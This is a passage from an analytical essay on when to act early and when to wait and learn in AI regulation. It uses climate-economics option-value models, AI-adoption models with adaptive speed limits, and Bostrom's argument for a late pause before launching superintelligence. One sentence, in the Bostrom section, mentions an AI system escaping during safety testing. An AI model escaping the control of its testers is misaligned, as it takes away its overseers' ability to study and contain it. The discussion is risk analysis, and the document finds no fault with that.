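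Epstein's other exception is closer to emergency preparedness. A firm must order machines well before it hires workers, and it learns more about the price of its product between the two decisions. The prospect of learning leads the firm to order fewer machines if workers can readily do the machines' job, but more if they cannot, because without the machines it could not respond to a high price. A government without inspectors or test facilities may be in a similar position if extra spending cannot quickly make up for their absence once a danger is clear.

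Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, deny that this is an exception. They measure flexibility by the range of output the firm can reach later, and by that measure a large stock of machines is the flexible choice when workers cannot replace them. They accept the savings case as a real exception but consider it special and probably unimportant in practice. In their simulations, it comes from a dislike of uneven consumption, not from risk aversion. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* adds that the effect holds when information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases.

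The disagreement is partly about definitions, but both definitions imply in practice that keeping options open can require spending little in one case and a lot in another, depending on what the decision-maker would need in order to use the answer.

### Irreversibility on both sides

In AI policy, both acting and waiting can have irreversible results. A government that builds a testing centre it turns out not to need cannot recover the construction costs. A licensing law can be nearly as hard to undo, because it creates an agency with staff and a group of companies that have paid for licences and do not want unlicensed competitors. If the government waits, a laboratory may publish model weights that it cannot recall, and a ministry may miss the last date when starting work would still have been useful.

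*Option values and the timing of climate policy* gives a rule for when to act early. Early action is preferable when the option value of preventing damage, plus the cost of catching up after doing too little, exceeds the option value of not spending, plus the cost of cutting back after doing too much. For the testing centre, cutting back might mean selling a building at a loss, while catching up might mean paying double for scarce engineers, or might be impossible.

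Irreversibility is also a matter of degree. *Climate change, mitigation and adaptation with uncertainty and learning* shows that when society can adapt to warming as well as prevent it, the irreversibility of emissions matters less, and the prospect of learning is more likely to favour doing less now. Similarly, if a developer publishes the weights of a model that is good at finding flaws in software, it cannot take them back, but software companies may still be able to repair the flaws. The effects of publication are therefore less final than they would be for a model that helps with something society has no defence against.

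### The argument for letting AI develop first

The economist David Friedman writes in *Climate* that "uncertainty that will be reduced over time is an argument against immediate action." He thinks policymakers should not simply act on the average of the possible outcomes, because the question is what to do now, and waiting brings information as well as drawbacks.

The same reasoning applies to AI regulation. Legislators do not know which harms will prove serious, and a law written for current systems may fail to address the problems of later ones while still burdening their developers. Companies cannot recover what they spend on compliance, and legislators are usually slow to repeal a law once an agency exists to enforce it. Existing law on fraud, negligence and discrimination continues to apply to people who use AI. If the early harms are small and repairable, the country loses little by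 observing them before it legislates, and it can then write better rules. The argument is strong where those conditions hold, as they may for some effects on jobs.

This argument does not work in general. Webster (2002), in *The Curious Role of "Learning" in Climate Policy*, shows that being able to learn later can make the best policy today either looser or stricter. To reach Friedman's conclusion, one also has to show that acting now forecloses more than waiting does. A government that waits leaves the matter to whoever is already acting. Companies go on releasing models, and hospitals and banks build their procedures around them, so a rule that would have been easy to follow at the start becomes hard to follow. *There Is No AI Plan Because Nobody Wants to Be Wrong*, an essay from the consultancy KO Insights, similarly argues that organisations that put off decisions about AI are also making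 a commitment, and that they do so without setting a date to review it.

If a rule takes two years to write and companies need another year to comply, the government needs three years' warning of the harm. Friedman anticipates the reply that time is short, and he is right that people can say this about almost any problem. But they can check whether it is true by comparing the rule's lead time with the warning they expect to get.

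Where the case for delay succeeds, it supports delaying only costly, lasting rules. Hiring technical staff and requiring companies to report serious incidents cost little and make later rules quicker to write, so there is no reason to put them off. Nor does the case for delay support a ten-year ban on AI regulation, because the purpose of delay is to keep the option to regulate, and a ban gives that up. A defender of the ban would have to argue from certainty instead. Pindyck (1990) notes in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that irreversible investment is especially sensitive to risk, so governments that want more of it should value stable and credible policy. This is a real consideration, but it favours any predictable regime, including a strict one.

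### Act then learn

Climate economists have studied the conflict between the two kinds of irreversibility since the early 1990s. Manne and Richels (1992), in *Buying Greenhouse Insurance*, treated early emissions cuts as insurance. They used Global 2100, a computer model of energy and the economy, to look for the best near-term policy for a government that does not yet know how far it will eventually have to cut emissions.

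This work compares two situations. Under *learn then act*, the government has the answer before its first decision. Under *act then learn*, it takes a first step without the answer and adjusts once it has it. The difference in expected cost is the value of having the answer at the start. *A sequential-decision strategy for abating climate change* uses the same approach to compare two first steps for the years 1992 to 2002, each followed by a least-cost policy. The moderate step relies on energy conservation alone, and the aggressive one adds a switch to other fuels.

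How large the first step should be depends heavily on what the government is insuring against. Yohe (2018), in *Hedging and tolerable windows*, reports that in most of the models in one large comparison, guarding against a very costly but unlikely outcome added only a small premium to efficient carbon taxes. When he instead required both the speed and the level of warming to stay within tight limits, unusually severe early emissions cuts seemed justified. He offered this as a hypothesis for others to test with more detailed models.

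The speed of learning matters because emissions continue while everyone waits. The *Working Group III* report of the IPCC, the UN's scientific panel on climate change, explains that any ceiling on the concentration of carbon dioxide implies a limit on total emissions. Keeping a strict ceiling within reach until the uncertainty ends therefore requires restraining emissions now. Suppose the strict ceiling allows 400 more units and the world emits 40 a year. If the uncertainty ends in year five, half the allowance is left and waiting has done limited harm. If it ends in year fifteen, the world would have to hold emissions below 27 a year from today to keep the ceiling possible. Slow learning thus strengthens the case for an early step, provided the strict ceiling might be the right one.

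*What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change* (Pindyck, 2020) gives a worked example with both irreversibilities. A government can cut emissions by 80 per cent now, at a cost of 6 per cent of GDP, and it faces the same choice again in 40 years, when it will know whether carbon dioxide does serious damage or none. The two outcomes are equally likely. Pindyck varies how much of today's emissions will still be in the air and how much the cuts cost. The last column of the table is not in his paper, but follows from his damage formula if the government never learns which outcome is true. All figures are percentages of GDP.

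| Assumptions | Cost of cutting now | Expected later cost avoided, with learning | Expected later cost avoided, without learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's emissions disappear | 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| None disappear | 6 | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| None disappear, and cuts cost more | 8 | 7.9 | 5.5 |

(Pindyck rounds the two 7.9 figures to 7.5 and 8.) Waiting is better if half the emissions disappear, but not if they all stay, in which case it is better to cut now. The two irreversibilities almost exactly balance at the higher cost.

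The last two columns give little support to waiting in order to learn. When half the emissions disappear, waiting is better because cutting costs more than it saves, and the prospect of learning makes no difference. When cuts cost 8, a government that expects to learn is nearly indifferent between cutting now and waiting, while one that expects to learn nothing should clearly wait. In Pindyck's formula, each extra unit of carbon dioxide does the most damage when there is little of it already, so early cuts are worth more to a government that will also cut later if the news is bad. With these numbers, a government will make those later cuts only if it gets the news. Real damage may not follow this pattern, but the example confirms Webster's claim that expecting to learn can favour stricter policy now.

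Pindyck declines to say which irreversibility dominates in reality. He thinks that the chance of catastrophe gives early action a substantial insurance value, and that it would therefore be wrong to simply wait. He is also cautious about how quickly research will reduce the uncertainty. Uncertainty about how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide grew between the IPCC's 2007 and 2014 reports, despite further research.

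Economists who model waiting have to assume how knowledge will improve over time, and their assumptions are often weak. *Climate learning scenarios for adaptation decision analyses* (Völz and Hinkel, 2023) reviews the assumptions used in studies of climate adaptation and concludes that most of the methods for generating them have little grounding in climate science. If that is true in a field with decades of measurements, a plan for AI that depends on an answer arriving in a particular year deserves at least as much suspicion.

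### Paying to shorten the lead time

In the readiness example, preparing for a sudden AI disruption costs 10 and takes two years, and a perfect answer in year two comes too late to use. Suppose the government can split the work. It immediately spends 3 on the slow parts, such as designs, legal powers and contracts with suppliers. With those in place, it can spend another 8 in year two and still be fully ready by the end of year three. The total is 11, which is 1 more than the cost without splitting the work.

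The government pays the 3 whatever happens. If it learns that AI will be fast, which has a probability of 0.2, it pays 8 more and then suffers the reduced loss of 30. Its expected cost is 3 + 0.2 × (8 + 30) = 10.6, compared with 16 for preparing fully now and 20 for waiting. The observe-and-update strategy therefore requires spending the 3 at the start, because otherwise the government would get the same answer in the same month but be unable to act on it.

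A rule against sunk costs under uncertainty would have ruled out buying the first stage, since the government cannot recover the 3 if AI turns out to be slow. But like the machines in Epstein's factory, the first stage makes the later information usable. If no such information were coming, buying the first stage would be a mistake, because the government would complete the preparation anyway at an expected cost of 17, which is 1 more than doing everything at once. The prospect of learning lowers the expected cost to 10.6, so the option value of the first stage is 6.4.

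Splitting the work also makes the decision less sensitive to forecasts.

| Probability of fast AI | Wait for the answer | Prepare fully now | Buy the first stage, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| 20% | 20 | 16 | 10.6 |
| 60% | 60 | 28 | 25.8 |
| 90% | 90 | 37 | 37.2 |

The advisers who put the probability at 5 and 20 per cent disagreed about preparing fully, but both can recommend the first stage, because it is the cheapest plan at any probability from about 5 to 87.5 per cent. At 5 per cent it is only just the cheapest.

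If the answer does not arrive in time, the government completes the preparation without it and pays 17 on average. Buying the first stage is still better than preparing fully now if the chance of a timely answer is above about 16 per cent.

The quality of the evidence matters more. If the government gets only the result of the 80/10 test in year two, its expected cost is 13.7, still well below the 16 it would pay to prepare fully now. With the 60/50 test, it would complete the preparation after either result and pay 17, so a government that expects only weak evidence should prepare fully now.

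Some of the saving comes from being able to stop. Suppose the government begins the ordinary preparation, which costs 5 in each of the two years, and can cancel at the start of year two if it learns then that AI will be slow. Its expected cost is 5 + 0.2 × (5 + 30) = 12. The right to cancel therefore saves 4, compared with 5.4 for the two-stage plan, and requires no redesign. A cancellation clause may therefore be the first thing to negotiate in a contract for a defence that the government might not need.

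If the first stage failed to shorten the remaining work, the government would have spent 3 and still faced the full 20.

### Rules built to be revised

A law can also include a *sunset clause*, which makes it expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it, or a *review clause*, which requires someone to re-examine it by a set date. If the legislature does nothing, as is most likely when it is busy or divided, a law with a sunset clause expires and a law with a review clause stays in force. A sunset clause therefore suits a rule that would do more harm by staying in force too long than by expiring. A review clause is safer for a rule against a severe and irreversible harm.

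The date in an expiry or review clause needs as much thought as the clause itself. If a law on AI testing expires after two years and the trials that would justify it take three, legislators will have to repeat their original argument with little new evidence. A review should happen while there is still time to start whatever measure might replace the rule and, if possible, after the relevant uncertainty is expected to resolve.

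The Montreal Protocol combined an early commitment with an unusually quick way to correct it. When governments signed it in 1987, as KO Insights recounts, researchers were still arguing over whether chlorine had destroyed the ozone over Antarctica or air currents had moved it. The treaty required countries to halve their production of CFCs. Under Article 2, paragraph 9, the parties can tighten the schedule for substances the treaty already covers through a decision that binds all of them without ratification. They try for consensus and can fall back on a two-thirds vote. Adding a new substance still takes an amendment, which governments have to ratify individually.

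The treaty also requires a scientific assessment at least every four years, so the parties don't have to agree each time to hold one. They soon used the procedure for adjusting the schedule, replacing the 50 per cent cut in 1990 with a complete phase-out by 2000. In 1992 they brought the date for developed countries forward to 1996. If the treaty had fixed its schedule, each change would have needed a new round of ratification.

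KO Insights recommends dividing decisions about AI in the same way, into a firm commitment to a direction and a separate schedule that can change. A legislature might write the purpose of a testing requirement into law and let a regulator adjust which models it covers. The comparison has limits. The parties to the protocol could measure CFCs in tonnes and tighten one number, but AI has no such quantity, and a new way of building models can make an old threshold irrelevant. Each such change would be like adding a new substance to the treaty, which requires the slow procedure.

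Revisable rules also create uncertainty for the people who must follow them. A company deciding whether to build an expensive testing system faces the same choice as the factory owner. If the requirement may lapse next year, the company has good reason to postpone building the system, and the rule achieves less while it is in force. The Montreal Protocol largely avoided this problem because chemical companies could expect any change in the schedule to tighten the limits, so money spent on replacing CFCs was unlikely to be wasted. An AI rule that regulators might loosen or tighten would give companies less reason to invest early, unless the regulators also published their grounds for doing either.

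## How learning changes the best pace for a risky technology

The laboratory deciding whether to publish its model weights gains from waiting only if it learns in the meantime how common misuse would be. It might learn this through *learning by waiting*, which means finding out about a technology as time passes, for example because researchers elsewhere study similar models. Or the knowledge might come only from *learning by doing*, which means finding out by developing or using the technology further.

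A slow start lets people learn about a danger at little sacrifice if time alone reveals it, but if only use reveals the danger, a slow start prolongs the uncertainty that was the reason for going slowly. Since 2023, economists have built models of AI on each assumption, and these can lead to opposite conclusions about the best pace.

### When time alone reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy in which each of many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw that will one day cause a disaster, damaging every sector that uses it and leaving some unable to switch back. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities, because a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it.

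Nobody knows at the start whether the flaw exists. If it does, the risk of disaster is constant over time, so each year without a disaster makes society more confident that there is no flaw. In the paper's example, the initial probability of a flaw is 20 per cent, and a flaw would take 20 years on average to cause a disaster. After 20 years without one, the probability of a flaw has fallen to 8 per cent.

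A planner who cares about the whole economy should switch a sector to the new technology when

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη · [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

The left side is the extra output from switching now, where *Qₙ* and *Qₒ* are the quality of the new and old technologies and *α* is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss. The chance of a disaster at that moment is *μλ*, the probability of a flaw times the rate at which flaws appear. If a disaster happens, the sector is stuck with probability *η*. A stuck sector loses the old technology's output forever and suffers damage *δ* in excess of what the new technology produces. The first loss grows at the old technology's rate *gₒ* and the second at the new technology's rate *gₙ*, and the planner discounts both at rate *ρ*.

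Because *μ* falls with every year that passes without a disaster, the planner starts with the sectors where damage would be smallest and adds the others as confidence grows. The table applies the formula to the paper's example, in which the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the discount rate is 4 per cent.

| Quiet years so far | Probability of a flaw | Sectors switched if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year | Sectors switched if it improves by 3.8% a year |
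|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. The paper's most surprising result is that the better technology gets a slight head start but then spreads more slowly, taking almost 60 years to reach every sector, compared with a little over 40 for the other (last column).

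Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons. The first is that the damage in a stuck sector grows along with the technology. At a growth rate of 2.6 per cent, the discounted value of all future damage is 71 times the first year's damage, and at 3.8 per cent it is 500 times. The second is that delay sacrifices little of the benefit when most of it lies far in the future. Waiting ten years gives up 13 per cent of the discounted output of a technology that grows at 2.6 per cent, but only 2 per cent if it grows at 3.8 per cent.

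The paradox depends heavily on the discount rate. It is strong in the example because 3.8 per cent is close to 4. With a discount rate of 8 per cent and everything else unchanged, the formula has the faster technology reaching every sector after about 17 years and the slower one after about 26, the order most people would expect. The paradox also requires damage to rise in step with capability and exceed the technology's benefits. Acemoglu and Lensman note that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation can prevent misuse.

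The paper's case for regulation is less fragile. Private firms bear only part of the damage, so they adopt too early and perhaps in the wrong order. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-made disinformation that harms everyone else, so one of the most dangerous uses could be among the first adopted. A separate tax for each sector could correct this but would require very detailed knowledge. A simpler remedy is to bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leave the others free. The paper proves that some rule of this kind is better than no regulation whenever firms in every sector bear less than the full damage.

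The decisive assumption is that society learns about the new technology's risks at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. In the example with slower growth, no sector uses the technology for about the first 18 years, yet the probability of a flaw still halves in that time. Acemoglu and Lensman say they made learning independent of adoption mostly for simplicity, and suggest that people can gradually recognise misuses before a technology is fully rolled out. They also concede that early adoption might help people learn, which could justify experiments in a few sectors.

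### When harms appear only through use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that wider use of AI makes its harms more likely to be noticed. In the first of his model's two periods, a planner chooses what share of the economy uses AI. If AI is harmful, the chance that anyone notices before the second period equals that share. The planner therefore learns nothing if no one uses AI, and finds out for certain whether it is harmful if the whole economy does.

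Suppose, using invented numbers, that full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and does damage of 4 if AI is harmful, and that the planner weights the second period at 0.9. If learning were impossible, the planner should allow AI only when the probability of harm was below 25 per cent. At a probability of 35 per cent, full use has an expected net loss of 0.4 in the first period, but it also reveals whether AI is harmful. If AI is harmful, the planner withdraws it. If it is harmless, which has a probability of 0.65, it brings a benefit of 1 in the second period, so the expected benefit after weighting is 0.585. The trial is therefore worth 0.185 overall, and the planner should allow AI everywhere even though the probability of harm is above 25 per cent.

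In general, with benefit *b*, damage *d* and a weight *δ* on the second period, full use is worthwhile if the probability of harm is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). Here that is 39 per cent. (Some formulas printed in the manuscript contain slips, so the figures here are worked out from its stated payoffs.)

This calculation assumes that the planner can withdraw AI. If adoption is irreversible, the planner must keep the share they allowed in the first period. The table shows the best share in each case. The last two columns replace learning by doing with what Gans calls "lab learning", in which researchers find any harm with a fixed probability, here 50 per cent, whether or not anyone uses AI.

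| Probability of harm | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible | Lab learning, reversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 100% | 0% |
| 28% | 0% | 100% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When adoption is reversible, learning by doing favours faster adoption wherever the planner would otherwise have stayed out. When adoption is irreversible, learning by doing makes both optimists and pessimists more moderate. At 20 per cent, the planner holds back about a third of the economy so that it can still be spared if the news is bad. At 28 per cent, a planner who would otherwise have allowed no adoption allows 42 per cent in order to learn more. Lab learning never gives anyone a reason to adopt sooner. If adoption is also irreversible, lab learning can justify holding off entirely, which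 is close to Acemoglu and Lensman's conclusion.

Gans mainly considers familiar harms, such as lost jobs, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity. His argument supports learning about catastrophes in this way much less. If the damage is 100 instead of 4, the cut-off for reversible adoption is 1.9 per cent, compared with 1 per cent without learning. Withdrawing a system also does not undo the damage it has already done.

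The model also assumes that the chance of noticing harm rises in proportion to use. This makes small trials look nearly useless, though in practice a modest trial may reveal most problems. Suppose that letting a tenth of the economy use AI reveals harm 60 per cent of the time. If adoption is irreversible and the probability of harm is 28 per cent, this trial is worth 0.29 to the planner. Under Gans's assumption of proportionality, the best plan is to open 42 per cent of the economy, which is worth 0.03. Where a small trial reveals that much, the need to learn from use does not justify a fast rollout.

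Laboratory tests predict the real-world effects of drugs and building materials well because these products behave in much the same way outside the laboratory. Gans thinks laboratory tests are less informative for AI that changes how people behave. A study might find that chatbots make school assessment harder and demotivate students, without detecting the personal tutoring that develops over several years. A social media algorithm could also pass a laboratory test if its harm appears only once millions of people use it.

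### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Both kinds of learning are probably at work with AI, and a regulator may not know how much a company has learned from either. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for this by putting knowledge on a grid, with time on one axis and the level of the technology, meaning how far a company has developed or deployed it, on the other. Moving along either axis can bring information, but the company cannot return to a lower level. Some facts, such as a side effect that takes years to develop in heavy users, may appear only at a high level and after enough time. New information can also change how earlier results should be interpreted.

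The company in the model knows at least as much as the regulator. It gives more weight to good outcomes relative to bad ones than society does, because it keeps much of the profit while other people bear much of the harm. The regulator can use taxes, subsidies, bans or any mixture of them, and can base them on the company's whole history.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an *adaptive speed limit*. At each date the regulator caps the level, charging the company nothing for staying below the cap and prohibiting it from going above. The cap is the level the regulator would choose if they ran the technology themselves using only their own information. It can rise after good news, but it stays where it is after bad news because the company cannot undo what it has already built or released.

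Suppose a regulator can license an AI product in 1, 3 or 10 regions, and no region can give it up once it has started. If the product is safe, each region gains 1 a year. If it is dangerous, each region loses 9 a year. The probability of danger is 20 per cent, and the decision covers three years without discounting. If the product is dangerous, the chance of a warning in a given year is 20 per cent when no region uses it, 60 per cent when one region does, and 90 per cent when three or more do. There are no false alarms. (All of these numbers are invented.)

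A regulator who works backwards from year three should set the following caps.

| News | Probability | Cap in year 1 | Cap in year 2 | Cap in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in year 1 | 12% | 1 region | 1 region | 1 region |
| Warning in year 2 | 7.2% | 1 region | 3 regions | 3 regions |
| No warning in either year | 80.8% | 1 region | 3 regions | 10 regions |

After one quiet year, the probability of danger falls to 9 per cent, which is low enough for three regions but too high for ten. After a second quiet year, it falls to 1 per cent, and the regulator opens all ten.

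This policy is worth 2.4 on average. Any fixed schedule that licenses the product at all would lose money on average, because each open region loses an average of 1 a year at the original probability of danger. For example, opening 1, 3 and then 10 regions regardless of the news would lose 14 on average. The policy's whole value therefore comes from the ability to stop. Waiting a year before the first licence would reduce that value to about 0.75, because researchers learn little while nobody uses the product.

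### What the speed limit guarantees

Suppose the company in this example bears only a third of the harm. Without the speed limit, it would open three regions in the first year and, if there was no warning, all ten in the second. That would be best for the company, but society's expected loss would be 0.3. With the speed limit, the company opens as many regions as the cap allows each year, and society gets the expected gain of 2.4.

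The regulator also benefits if the company knows more than it admits. Suppose the company's own engineers find half of the dangers that the public warnings missed in year one. Even a company that bears only a third of the harm loses by expanding a product it knows to be dangerous, so it stays in one region although the cap allows three. Society's expected gain rises to 4.1, even though the regulator has learned nothing.

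Theorem 1 of Koh and Sanguanmoo generalizes this. No rule the regulator could adopt has a better worst case for society than the adaptive speed limit. Each rule's worst case is drawn from every way the company might be learning privately and every set of preferences that leans towards risk in the way described.

The proof first shows that no rule can guarantee society a better result than the regulator would get by running the technology directly, because the company may know nothing the regulator doesn't. It then shows that a speed limit guarantees at least that result. If the company goes up to the limit, society gets what the regulator would have chosen. If the company stops short, it must have a reason strong enough to give up profits it values highly, and that reason is more than enough to justify the slower pace for society.

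The last step works only because the company errs toward too little caution. A cap cannot correct a company that is too cautious, perhaps because it fears lawsuits over harms that the public would accept in return for the benefits. The guarantee also concerns only worst-case performance, so a regulator who knew a great deal about the company might do better on average with another rule.

More seriously, the theorem protects the regulator against ignorance of the company, but not against errors in the regulator's own model. The regulator calculates the cap from their beliefs about how warnings arrive. If warnings in the example are only a third as frequent as the regulator thinks, the same policy has an expected loss of 7.0 instead of an expected gain of 2.4. The ozone models of the early 1980s failed in this way, when people were measuring the wrong thing and found the lack of warning signs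 reassuring.

### Why the regulator would keep to the rule

A rule is *time-consistent* if the regulator still wants to follow it when the time comes. Many rules that look sensible don't meet this condition. For example, a regulator may announce a permanent cap to make a company careful, then want to lift it after good news. A company that expects this may change its behaviour to influence the later rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare this to a known problem in the economics of monopoly, where customers delay buying because they expect the seller to cut the price later.

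Their definition requires that the regulator have no better way to continue from any point the company could reach, including points it should never reach under the rule. One way to continue is better than another if it does at least as well whatever the company knows and wants, and strictly better in at least one case. Theorem 2 shows that when the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that meets this definition and also gives the best worst-case guarantee.

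Other rules share the guarantee. In the licensing example, the regulator could charge the company a deposit in year one and refund it when the company expands to the year-two cap. A company without private information would expand anyway, so the worst case is the same. But if its engineers had found a danger, a refund of more than 12 might tempt it to expand, because it would cover the cost of going from one region to three, which is 6 a year for two years. In year two, the regulator would rather cancel the refund so that a worried company could stop. The company can foresee this, so it has no reason to believe the promise. The speed limit requires no such promise, because the cap is always where the regulator wants it at that moment.

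This is useful for observe-and-update, which depends on people doing later what they said they would do. The theorem implies that a rule can be credible without a penalty for breaking it, provided it always requires what the regulator will think best at the time. But the theorem assumes that the regulator's aims stay the same. A new government with other priorities, or an agency that has grown close to the industry, could move the cap for reasons unrelated to evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how anyone would monitor and enforce them.

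The results also hold if waiting makes the technology safer as well as better understood. For example, researchers may find a vaccine or a technical safeguard, or legislators may pass a law. The regulator then has another reason to go slowly and calculates a different cap, but the form of the rule is the same.

### Pausing late instead of early

The level in that model combines building a system with releasing it, but a developer can separate the two. A company can finish building an AI system and study it for months before releasing it. If most of the knowledge comes from having the system rather than releasing it, the best plan may be to build quickly and release slowly.

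The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that a successful launch would end ageing and raise this to about 1,400. On those numbers, launching immediately gives them a higher life expectancy than never launching, even if the launch has a 96 per cent chance of killing everyone.

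The better question is how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. In his basic model, the best delay is

t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where *p₀* is the risk of catastrophe today and *r* is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. The annual death rates before and after a successful launch are *m₀* = 1/40 and *m₁* = 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. With an initial risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives the following delays.

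| Reduction in risk per year of safety work | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The reductions are relative, so a 10 per cent reduction lowers a risk of 50 per cent to 45 per cent. The best delay is longest when progress in reducing the risk is neither very slow nor very fast. Waiting is pointless if progress is very slow, since people die in the meantime and the risk hardly changes, and a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast.

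Progress in safety research may also change speed. Bostrom distinguishes a first phase, before anyone has artificial general intelligence (AGI), from a second, when a system exists but nobody has yet deployed it widely. In the first phase, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess what AGI will be like. Once it exists, they can run it under controlled conditions, look for failures and use it to help with the research. He expects a "safety windfall" of very rapid progress for some weeks or months and fast progress for about another year. He then expects progress to slow again because the easier problems will have been solved.

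Suppose that without a pause, each person has a 20 per cent risk of dying from the launch. An early pause, with a year of research before the system is finished, reduces the risk to 18 per cent. A late pause, with a year spent studying the finished system, reduces it to 10 per cent. (These risk figures are invented.) About 2.5 per cent of people now alive would die during either year. Without a pause, a person has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the launch. With an early pause, the chance of living through the year and then surviving the launch is still about 80 per cent, so the pause doesn't improve the person's chances. With a late pause, it is about 88 per cent.

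Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some versions of his model, it is even best to speed up the first phase to reach the windfall sooner. The recommended pause is usually between a few months and a few years.

A late pause is worth more than an early one only if the finished system teaches researchers much more than its predecessors did. It must also be safe to study, because a system that escapes during testing has in effect been launched. The world has to stay reasonably stable while nearly finished systems spread. Bostrom finds that a higher death rate in the second phase, from new weapons for example, shortens the best pause. Finally, someone has to be able to stop at that point. A developer with competitors a few months behind may not be able to, a problem the next section takes up. Bostrom assumes the windfall without measuring it, because studying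 the real system seems likely to be more productive, and his recommended timing follows from that assumption.

In another version, researchers do not know how risky the system is and test it repeatedly as they improve it. The best plan then has no fixed launch date. The developer launches soon if the system keeps passing the tests and waits longer if it keeps failing.

### Whose lives the calculation counts

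The Swedish mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He objects that it leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom's earlier work did much to establish. He also thinks Bostrom ignores what people want. If asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, he thinks, most people would find even 1 per cent absurd. He argues that nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

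Bostrom does state the restriction. The paper's subtitle refers to "existing people", and he leaves the interests of future generations to later work. He writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he lists ways a pause could go wrong and a few possible benefits of calling for one. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. It may also move research to less careful developers or become permanent. Häggström regards the restriction as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the conclusions while others act on them. Anyone who reads the paper will see the restriction, but someone who hears only the nautical maxim will not know that it leaves out future generations.

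How much that omission matters can be estimated by adding a term to Bostrom's basic formula. Take the case with an initial risk of 50 per cent and a reduction of 10 per cent a year, where the best delay was 9.4 years. If the survival of future generations counts as much as the long lives of everyone now alive, the best delay is about 17 years. If it counts ten times as much, the delay is about 39 years. (This leaves out other threats to humanity's survival during the wait, which would shorten it.)

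A late pause still has an advantage if future people count, because researchers learn just as much from the finished system whoever benefits. But counting future people justifies a longer pause and weakens the case for hurrying through the first phase, since the main harm from delay is the deaths of people alive today. Häggström's point about consent is a separate issue, which changing the formula would not address.

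### Which kind of learning applies

Several of the disagreements between these models depend on facts about learning that people could at least partly check. The most important is how the chance of finding a harm changes with the scale of use. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that scale makes no difference, while Gans assumes that the chance rises in proportion to the scale of use. Investigators could use incident records to check whether developers found each serious problem with past AI systems before release, during a limited trial or only after wide use. If developers found most problems before release, it makes sense to wait for test results. If limited trials revealed most of them, regulators should expand access in stages. The records would support Gans's case for rapid adoption only if most problems appeared only after wide use.

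The delay between use and visible harm also matters. Acemoglu and Lensman mention that schools may be unable to give up language models even if it becomes clear that the models harm learning. If that harm takes five years to show up in exam results, doubling the number of schools using the models will not make it appear sooner. It may make the eventual result more precise, but will also expose twice as many students. A regulator who wants to learn from use therefore needs to know how long each kind of harm takes to appear.

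Attempts to withdraw AI systems would provide evidence about whether adoption is reversible. Adoption is closer to Gans's reversible case if hospitals and banks have dropped AI tools within months of finding a fault, and closer to the irreversible case if they kept using a faulty tool because staff had lost the skill to work without it. Reversibility may also differ between two releases of the same system, because a company can withdraw access to a model it runs on its own servers but not to one whose weights it has published.

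Researchers could test for a safety windfall by comparing what they learned about a model in the months before and after it was finished. They could also check how well tests on one generation of models predicted the faults of the next. If the predictions were good, early research would be worth more than Bostrom assumes, and there would be less reason to rush to finish the system.

The history of AI so far is harder to interpret. In 2023, an open letter called on laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Koh and Sanguanmoo, writing in June 2026, think the call seems premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal by building them. That is some evidence for learning by doing. But we don't know how much researchers would have learned by studying the existing systems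 for longer, and a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about a danger that might first appear in more capable systems.

Nobody can collect a record of past cases for such a danger, so regulators have to rely on near misses, controlled experiments and tests of weaker systems. These are closer to lab learning than to learning from use. The best pace may therefore differ between uses of the same AI model. A government could allow its wide use in office software, where use reveals faults and a firm can switch back, but wait for laboratory results before letting it give detailed help with experiments on viruses.

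## Waiting when rivals may not wait

A government can make companies in its jurisdiction wait for laboratory results, and a developer can study a finished AI system for a year before releasing it. But neither controls what competitors do in the meantime. Waiting is worthwhile because it lets them choose later, when they know more, and a competitor who goes ahead can take that choice away.

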